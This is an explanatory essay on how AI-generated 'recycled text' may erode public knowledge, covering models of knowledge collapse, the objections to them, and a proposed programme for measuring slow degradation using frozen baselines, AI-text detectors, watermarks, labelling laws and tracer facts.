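Knowledge can collapse completely if people's effort responds strongly enough to its reward. The threshold is an elasticity of 4, at which a 1% fall in the reward reduces effort by about 4%. When little general knowledge is left, halving it reduces the effort needed to maintain it to about a quarter. With an elasticity of 2, people's actual effort falls only to about half, so knowledge recovers. With an elasticity of 6, actual effort falls to about an eighth, which is too little, so knowledge keeps shrinking towards zero.

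Above an elasticity of 4, there is a tipping point. Knowledge that starts above it settles at a high level, and knowledge that starts below it disappears. More accurate AI lowers the high level and raises the tipping point. To use invented numbers, the high level might fall from 70 to 50 while the tipping point rises from 20 to 40, until they meet at 45. If accuracy rises further, there is no stable high level, and knowledge declines to zero wherever it started. The long-run level of knowledge therefore drops abruptly even though AI improves smoothly.

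Recovery would then take more than a slight reduction in accuracy. According to a summary from the MIT Stone Center, the model's policy prescription is a temporary moratorium on such AI until knowledge is back above the tipping point, then a permanent cap on accuracy. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) considers deliberately imprecise AI politically and competitively infeasible, with a few exceptions. In the model, making it easier for people to share what they learn has fewer drawbacks and always improves welfare.

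Acemoglu and colleagues describe their analysis as purely theoretical and don't measure the elasticity that the tipping point depends on. They cite evidence that activity on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions, fell as people turned to AI tools. This supports one step in their argument but is little help in determining whether the elasticity exceeds 4.

The assumption that AI adds no general knowledge is already false in some fields, since AI systems can discover new proofs and algorithms that a computer can check. In an extension of the model where AI does add some, the worst outcome is a low level of general knowledge instead of none. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model's generations never overlap, so it has no older people who learned before the new tools arrived and can still teach others. Robbins argues that including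 them would change the results on stability.

A related model, in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), is closer to recycling because its AI system pools information and updates over time. In this model, if the system updates too quickly, no robust way of weighting its training data improves learning across a broad range of conditions. Specialised local systems improve learning, and replacing them with a single global system worsens learning about at least one subject.

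### Objections and replies

Slow harms give people time to adapt. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. for including only feedback that makes matters worse. Societies also reflect on what is happening to them and fight back, as English textile workers did in 1811 and American screenwriters did in 2023.

Kulveit and colleagues reply that resistance is difficult because each part of society puts pressure on the others. Companies that profit from replacing workers can use those profits to influence laws and public opinion, and a country that holds back may fall behind its rivals. Jedlička's examples still show that the outcome Kulveit and colleagues describe is far from inevitable. The examples are less reassuring about recycled text, because readers of a shortened article, unlike the textile workers, usually don't know what they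 are losing.

*Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes a simulation by Collins and colleagues of Rogers' paradox, in which easy copying brings a population no lasting benefit because too few people gather new information. Adding an AI system to copy from did not remove the paradox, but letting people learn for themselves after copying failed did. This remedy works only when people can tell that copying has failed.

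Developers and readers also have reasons to filter. Technology companies already spend a lot of time and money cleaning the data they collect, as Snoswell points out, and carefully selected synthetic data can improve a model. This is good evidence that the collapse of commercial models is not inevitable. But a company has little reason to fix problems in a language that few of its customers use, and a filter for AI-written text would let through an article that a person wrote from a chatbot's answer. Readers can look for other sources, as Peterson expects some to do, but they first have to suspect that something is missing.

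Old archives survive, and in many of the training experiments, keeping the original data limited the damage. People are therefore very unlikely to lose all existing knowledge of a well-documented subject. But archives can't replace new research, a limit that Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar identify with their model. A collection from 2020 has nothing about a disease discovered in 2030, so somebody still has to study the disease and publish the results.

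Finally, calling such harms existential may stretch the word. Civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity, and the philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as a single decisive event, which excludes an accumulation of smaller ones. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected than any earlier civilisation, and cites how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can spread worldwide, but it doesn't support her sixth premise, that society would never recover.

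She also mentions a weaker version of her hypothesis, "accumulative AI catastrophic risk", which would not require permanent damage. Recycled text fits this version better, as one of several conditions that could make an emergency harder to manage.

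## Detecting slow degradation

A decline too small to notice in any one year becomes visible only if someone repeats the same measurement for many years. No organisation appears to do this for recycled text. The monitoring programme proposed below combines methods from published studies, but nobody has run it as a whole. Once a year, it would compare the public web with a *frozen baseline*, a fixed sample from before language models came into wide use.

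### What to measure

Average accuracy is a poor way to detect slow degradation because gains on well-known facts can hide losses on rare ones. Suppose nine tenths of a test's questions are about well-known facts and one tenth are about rare ones. If accuracy rises from 95% to 96% on the well-known facts and falls from 20% to 15% on the rare ones, the average rises from 87.5% to 87.9%, even though the number of correct answers about rare facts has fallen by a quarter. Average accuracy can also stay level while the answers come to depend on fewer sources, as it did in the search experiment by Yu and colleagues.

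The programme would therefore test rare facts separately. Researchers would write questions from reference works that predate ChatGPT and have a language model answer them using pages from each year's web archive. They would have to use the same model and search tool throughout, because a newer model would probably score higher even if the web had become worse. They would also leave out questions the model can answer from memory, since those answers don't depend on the web pages.

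One way to measure variety is to ask questions with several documented answers, such as disputed birth dates, and count how many of those answers the retrieved pages still contain. Counting independent original sources is slower, because someone has to find out where each page got its information so that ten rewrites of one agency report count as one source.

To measure provenance, the researchers would take a random sample of claims and calculate the share that cite a real supporting document. An organisation that edits its own documents with AI could also run the inverse-edit test, which measures losses without an expert's model answer.

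### A baseline from before late 2022

Web archives from before ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 contain very little text from language models. Visokay and colleagues therefore used 30 snapshots from 2019 to 2021 to measure how often their detector was wrong. The errors clustered on particular websites, a pattern that a benchmark alone would not have revealed. The detector was probably reacting to page templates.

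An old archive can still be an unfair baseline. If researchers choose facts from 2022 pages, some will be missing by 2025 because websites close. To allow for this, they could first measure the normal rate of loss. If 3% of the facts in a 2019 snapshot had disappeared by 2022, and 5% of a similar set disappeared between 2022 and 2025, only the additional 2 percentage points would need a new explanation.

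The mix of pages also changes. Visokay and colleagues found that the share of eligible pages with at least 300 words rose from 49.1% in 2019 to 54.3% in 2026. Detectors work better on longer texts, so this change alone would make them find more AI text. Researchers can avoid the problem by keeping the weight of each page length, language and type of website constant across waves.

For small languages, a baseline from 2022 is too late. Thompson and colleagues found that machine translations were already common in those languages before 2020, so the baseline would include some of the damage. Printed books, or texts collected by speakers of the language, would be safer baselines.

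### How many questions it takes

Suppose that the fixed model starts with 20% accuracy on rare facts and loses half a percentage point a year. Researchers commonly want an 80% chance of detecting a real change (80% *power*) and at most a 5% chance of reporting a change in either direction when there is none (a 5% two-sided test). With a fresh random sample of questions in each wave, they need about

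n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

questions per wave. Here p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies, and the factor of 7.85 follows from the chosen power and error rate. To detect one year's change, from 20% to 19.5%, they need just over 99,000 questions per wave. To detect the change over four years, from 20% to 18%, they need about 6,000. The second change is four times as large, and the number of questions falls with the square of the change, so it is about 16 times smaller.

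The researchers have to compare each year's accuracy with the baseline as well as with the previous year's. With 6,000 questions a year, a comparison between consecutive years has only about a one in ten chance of detecting a fall of half a percentage point. Researchers who made only that comparison could correctly report no significant change almost every year while accuracy fell from 20% to 15% over a decade.

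Asking the same questions in every wave makes the test much more sensitive. A fresh sample may happen to contain harder questions than the last one, but a repeated set is equally hard each time. What matters then is how many questions change from right to wrong or back. If 2% change from right to wrong in a year and 1.5% change from wrong to right, the number needed to detect that year's fall is about

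7.85 × (0.02 + 0.015) / 0.005²

or 11,000 instead of 99,000. Over four years, with 7% changing from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right, about 2,350 questions are enough.

Repeated questions are useful only while they stay secret. If someone posts them online with the answers, the next web archive will include that page, and the model's search tool may find it. If 62 of every 10,000 questions leaked each year and the model answered all the leaked ones correctly, the gain would cancel the half-point fall, and the researchers would see no change.

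Running the model on their own computers would help the researchers avoid leaks, because a company might train on questions sent to its assistant. They could also replace a tenth of the questions each year with new ones of similar difficulty. If the model began to do better on the old questions than on the new ones, leakage would be the likely reason.

### An alarm threshold chosen in advance

With enough measurements, some will look alarming by chance. Testing four measures every year for ten years produces 40 tests. If nothing is changing and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or 87%. Lowering each test's false-alarm rate to 0.125% keeps that chance below 5%, but requires roughly twice as many questions for the same power.

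The researchers should publish the threshold before the first wave, so that nobody can move it after seeing the results. They should also say what they will do if a measure crosses it. A sensible first step would be to repeat the test with a reserve set of questions, which takes little effort and would expose many mistakes.

### Detectors that go out of date

To link a decline to AI, the researchers also need to know how much AI text there is, and the detectors they would use can fail suddenly. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) had 23 model versions from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba rewrite 4,000 scientific abstracts from before ChatGPT. They trained detectors that wrongly flagged 1% of human abstracts.

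A detector trained on text from the same model version it was checking caught almost all the rewrites. Detectors trained only on a company's earlier versions still caught at least 85% of the rewrites by 18 of the 20 versions that had predecessors. But they caught only 26.6% of those by GPT-5 and 3.8% of those by Meta's Muse-Glimmer, the newest model in the study. A detector's age is therefore a poor guide to whether it still works, because it can miss most of the text from a single new model.

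Covering all 23 versions at once meant a trade-off between catching rewrites and wrongly flagging human abstracts. Nakajima and Mizuno ran 23 specialised detectors side by side, which caught nearly every rewrite but wrongly flagged 11.9% of human abstracts. A single detector trained on all the versions wrongly flagged only 0.8% of human abstracts but missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites. The commercial detector Pangram 3.3.2 wrongly flagged only one of 5,000 human abstracts, but missed 6.5% of GPT-5's rewrites and 79.8% of Muse-Glimmer's.

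Developers can update a detector to catch a new model's text, but only after the model is out. In *Hitting a Moving Target*, Ren, Raghavan and Garg (2026) found that Pangram flagged 34% of abstracts written by GPT-5.4 when the model came out in March 2026, and far more after an update in May. The next version, Pangram 4, flagged at most a quarter of the passages by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 in *SnapJudge* (2026). *SnapJudge* also found that adding passages from these two models, about 1.5% of the training data, raised its own detector's success on GPT-6 Astra's mathematical proofs from 27% to 65%.

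General-purpose models may be less fragile as detectors. In *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol judged whether stories were human or AI-written about as accurately for 200 stories newer than their training cutoffs as for earlier fiction. But the same two models had written all the AI text in the new set, so the test shows little about how well they detect text from unfamiliar models.

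If a detector becomes less sensitive, AI text can seem to decline when it hasn't. Suppose that a quarter of all pages contain AI text in two successive years, but text from new models is harder to detect, so the detector's sensitivity falls from 80% to 40%. With a false-positive rate of 1%, the flagged share falls from about 21% to 11%. The usual correction for detector error fixes this only if researchers know the new sensitivity, so they have to test the detector on text from current models in every wave. They should also keep the sampled pages so that they can score them again with a better detector.

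Nakajima and Mizuno suggest comparing the vocabulary of a new model's text with that of earlier models, as an early warning that needs no new detector. The two versions that the detectors failed on, GPT-5 and Muse-Glimmer, also differed most in vocabulary from their nearest predecessors.

### Word counts across a whole collection

It is often possible to estimate how much AI text a collection contains without classifying any single document. Suppose that a certain word appears in 1% of human abstracts and 5% of AI-written ones. If it now appears in 2% of all abstracts, the AI-written share is

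(2 − 1) / (5 − 1) = 25%

Real estimates combine evidence from many words. Nakajima and Mizuno cite one that put the share of AI-modified text in computer-science papers at up to 22% by September 2024.

The weak point is the figure for human writing. If people have started using the word more often, so that it now appears in 1.5% of human abstracts, the correct answer is about 14% instead of 25%. Such changes happen without AI. Ren and colleagues applied a widely used word-frequency method, with human text from 2010 as its baseline, to research abstracts from 2020, when almost nobody wrote them with AI. The method put the AI share at 15.1% of sentences.

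A frozen baseline works much better for checking facts than for checking style. The year of a historic fire stays the same, but writing habits change, and people may pick up phrases from the AI text they read. Updating the baseline for style would require recent writing that is known to be human, which is hard to obtain. Researchers could pay people to write under supervision, but the results may differ from what people normally publish.

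Ren and colleagues tried a partial remedy. Their program learned from a batch of unlabelled current abstracts and known AI text, so it needed no recent examples labelled as human. It consistently recognised about 90% of human sentences from 2010 to 2020, while an ordinary detector trained on 2010 text dropped from 86% to 73%. But the adaptive program was worse at catching AI text.

### Screening a training set

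A developer with a large collection of uncertain origin may want to know whether it contains much synthetic text before training on it. Myakala, Namburi and colleagues (2026), in *SynthSentry*, proposed a test for this in September 2026. It calculates three statistics for the collection:

- how varied the vocabulary is
- how quickly frequencies fall from common phrases to rare ones
- how much three small language models disagree about the predictability of each text, since they tend to agree more on machine-written text.

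It then measures how far these statistics are from those of a reference sample written before generative AI became common. The score is

s = √[(f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)]

where f holds the collection's three statistics and μ their averages in the reference sample. The matrix Σ describes how much the statistics normally vary and how they vary together. A difference that would be ordinary in clean text thus adds little to the score, and two statistics that usually move together don't count twice.

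The tests were very small. In the main one, the researchers mixed clean sentences with repetitive templates to make 36 collections of 20 documents each. The score's rank correlation with the contaminated share was 0.93, but the vocabulary statistic alone reached 0.97. Repetitive templates are easy to recognise by their vocabulary, so this was a weak test of the other two statistics. In another test, with documents from four small language models, the score ranked a random generated document above a random clean one 81–97% of the time, but the test used only 12 documents of each kind.

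When Myakala and colleagues set the alarm threshold directly from the scores of 15 reference documents, they wrongly flagged 21% of clean legal, clinical and encyclopedic texts, although they had aimed for 5%. When they instead used repeated samples from 100 separate documents, the false-alarm rate was between 4% and 7% for every type of text. Most of these texts came from templates, however, so real contracts or medical notes could give different results.

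In another test, the researchers removed the highest-scoring parts of a contaminated collection and trained a small model on the rest. The filtering brought no benefit, because the contamination had not harmed the model. When they removed three quarters of the collection, they also deleted some of the facts the model was supposed to learn.

Myakala and colleagues planned to test text from several generations of retraining but did not. SynthSentry may therefore detect synthetic text in general and be unable to distinguish carefully made synthetic data from the output of a degraded model. It is also slow, because the three-model step would take 3,700 to 7,000 hours per billion tokens on a single processor core. Graphics processors would be faster, but nobody has measured by how much.

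### Watermarks

A watermark is a statistical pattern that a company builds into its model's word choices. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence where "overcast" and "grey" would work equally well. Normally the model picks one at random. With a watermark, the choice depends on a secret key and the preceding words. It still looks random to a reader, but anyone with the key can check whether a text's word choices fit the pattern.

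Longer texts give stronger evidence of a watermark. In a simplified scheme, unmarked text matches the key in half of its word choices and marked text matches in 60%. In a passage with 100 choices, unmarked text has about a 3% chance of matching at least 60 times. With 1,000 choices, its chance of matching at least 600 times is less than one in a billion. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, reports that the drafters of the EU's marking code set a threshold of 200 tokens, or about 150 words, because they accepted that watermarking could lower the quality of very short texts.

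A watermark doesn't show whether a text is true, and it is weakest where accuracy matters most. In the title of Newton's *Principia Mathematica*, only "Mathematica" can correctly follow "Principia", so the watermark key has no word choice to influence. Code and bare lists of facts also leave few choices.

For recycled text, the larger problem is that the mark is in the wording. If a second company's model completely rewrites a marked article, the first mark disappears and the second model may add its own. A checker could then tell which model last wrote the text, but not that another model had handled it earlier or where its facts came from. Translation has the same effect, because the translating model chooses every word.

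Text without a watermark may still be AI-generated. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, heavy editing can remove the watermark, and several older Claude models may not mark text reliably if the user changes the temperature. People can also download open-weight models and run them without a watermark. Each company has its own key, so a researcher would need access to many detection services. Anthropic offers its service only to approved organisations, including independent researchers, regulators and the media.

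A mark can also make AI's role in a text look larger than it was. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) notes that the mark may appear in human writing that Claude only proofread or translated. Most companies began marking text only recently, so the number of marked pages will rise for some years even if AI use does not.

### Legal duties to mark and label

Article 50(2) of the European Union's AI Act now requires companies whose AI systems generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a machine-readable form. According to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026), systems launched on or after 2 August 2026 had to comply from that day, and older systems had until 2 December 2026. Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* confirms that the amendments to the Act that took effect on 27 July postponed some other duties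 but kept the August date for transparency.

A voluntary code of practice describes how to comply. According to Anthropic, about 190 organisations had signed it by August. Coverage of text was uneven then. Axios reported that Anthropic had announced watermarks for its new models worldwide, while OpenAI's marking focused on images and audio.

The Act also requires publishers to visibly label some AI text. The duty covers text on matters of public interest, according to *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) from the IDPC, Malta's data-protection regulator. Agence Europe's *European Commission publishes final voluntary ‘Code of Practice’ to help label content* adds that it applies only to content without human review or editorial control. A newspaper that publishes an AI summary after an editor has read it therefore needs no label,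 and a travel blog would usually fall outside the rule. Counting labels would miss most of the recycled text described so far.

China's Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content have applied since 1 September 2025. Companies must put a visible label on AI text in many services and a hidden one in the file's metadata. Unlike Article 50(2), the Chinese rules also bind the platforms that distribute the content. Platforms must check for the hidden label and tell users whether content is AI-generated, possibly AI-generated or suspected to be AI-generated. A company may leave out the visible label if a user asks it to and accepts responsibility for labelling, but it must keep a record for at least six months.

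Metadata stay with the file, so they disappear when someone copies a paragraph into a web page. The Chinese rules encourage watermarks within the content but do not require them. The EU's approach is therefore stronger in principle for copied text, as long as companies watermark it.

### Planted tracer errors

None of these tools shows how a particular claim spread. Some mapmakers added an invented street to their maps to catch rivals who copied them. Researchers could likewise publish a small error and watch where it turns up. The error has to be unusual enough that a model would be very unlikely to invent it independently.

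The invented eye condition bixonimania worked as a tracer, but it also misled chatbots and researchers. To be harmless, a tracer should be about something nobody would act on, such as the colour of a door in a building demolished a century ago. Before publishing it, the researchers running the test should get approval from an ethics committee and the website's owner, deposit a sealed description with an independent body, and set a date for correcting the page.

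Even with these precautions, researchers can correct their own page but not the copies. They would also be deceiving readers who have not agreed to take part. Planting an error is therefore hard to justify if a true statement would work as well.

To detect slow degradation, researchers could often track true facts instead of invented errors, which would show only how a falsehood spreads. An archive could publish facts that have never been online, perhaps from an old harbour register, in accurate but distinctive wording. Researchers could then check whether the facts reach AI answers and later web pages, and whether their dates, qualifiers and sources survive.

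The results would be more informative if researchers randomly assigned half of the facts to pages that ask AI companies' crawlers to stay away, and the other half to pages without that request. People could read both sets. If facts from the pages without the request turned up in AI answers far more often, crawling would probably explain the difference. Some crawlers ignore such requests, and users can paste any page into a chatbot, so the comparison would tend to understate AI's role.

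### Separating AI from other causes

Rare facts can become harder to find for reasons unrelated to language models, such as local newspapers closing, publishers putting articles behind paywalls, and old websites going offline. To isolate the effect of AI, researchers can compare parts of the web that contain different amounts of AI text.

Suppose accuracy on rare facts falls by 4 percentage points between 2022 and 2026 for topics with a lot of AI text, and by 1 point for topics with little. The extra 3 points are the estimated effect of AI text if both groups would otherwise have changed equally. Researchers can use snapshots from 2019 to 2022 to check whether the two groups moved together before AI text spread. This comparison needs more data than measuring a simple trend. Detecting a two-point difference takes about 12,000 fresh questions per group in each wave.

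Exposure to AI text varies enough for such comparisons. Visokay and colleagues estimate that AI text was 0.6 percentage points more common on English-only pages than on pages with no English in February 2023, and 15.8 points more common in August 2026. The gap between .com and .gov pages was still 18.9 points when the researchers gave both groups the same mix of languages, page lengths and link positions.

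Languages are difficult to compare. English has far more human text and more people to correct mistakes, so the same share of AI text might do less harm in English than in a small language. Translation can also carry mistakes from English into other languages, which would damage the comparison group too and make the effect of AI look smaller than it is. Comparing topics within one language avoids part of the problem.

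A more controlled test is to train two identical models on the same recent archive, one with the suspected AI pages and one without. If the model trained without those pages answers more questions about rare facts correctly, recycled text is a much more likely cause than newspaper closures, because the closed newspapers' coverage would be missing from both training sets.

Some publishers now block crawlers because they don't want AI companies to use their work, so human-written pages may disappear from archives. AI would then have caused a decline in the measurements even if recycled text had done no damage, which makes this cause particularly easy to misread. Researchers can check for it by visiting a sample of the missing pages directly.

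### A result that would show no degradation

Finding no significant change is weak evidence that nothing has changed. Suppose the model answers exactly 20% of questions correctly in both waves, with 6,000 fresh questions in each. The 95% confidence interval for the change is still plus or minus 1.4 percentage points, so the result is consistent with almost three years of decline at half a point a year.

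To support a claim of no degradation, researchers have to decide beforehand what loss would be too small to matter. If they choose 1 point of accuracy, the whole confidence interval for the change has to exclude losses of 1 point or more. If accuracy has not changed, they need about 25,000 fresh questions per wave for an 80% chance of getting this result, and far fewer if they reuse the same questions in each wave. They would need similar results for variety, independent sources and provenance, including in the languages and topics with the most AI text.

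They would also have to show that the programme can detect damage. One way is to replace a known share of the pages in an old snapshot with poor AI rewrites, then run the whole procedure without telling the analysts which snapshot was altered. If the analysts can't identify it, their finding no damage in the real web is little evidence that there is none.
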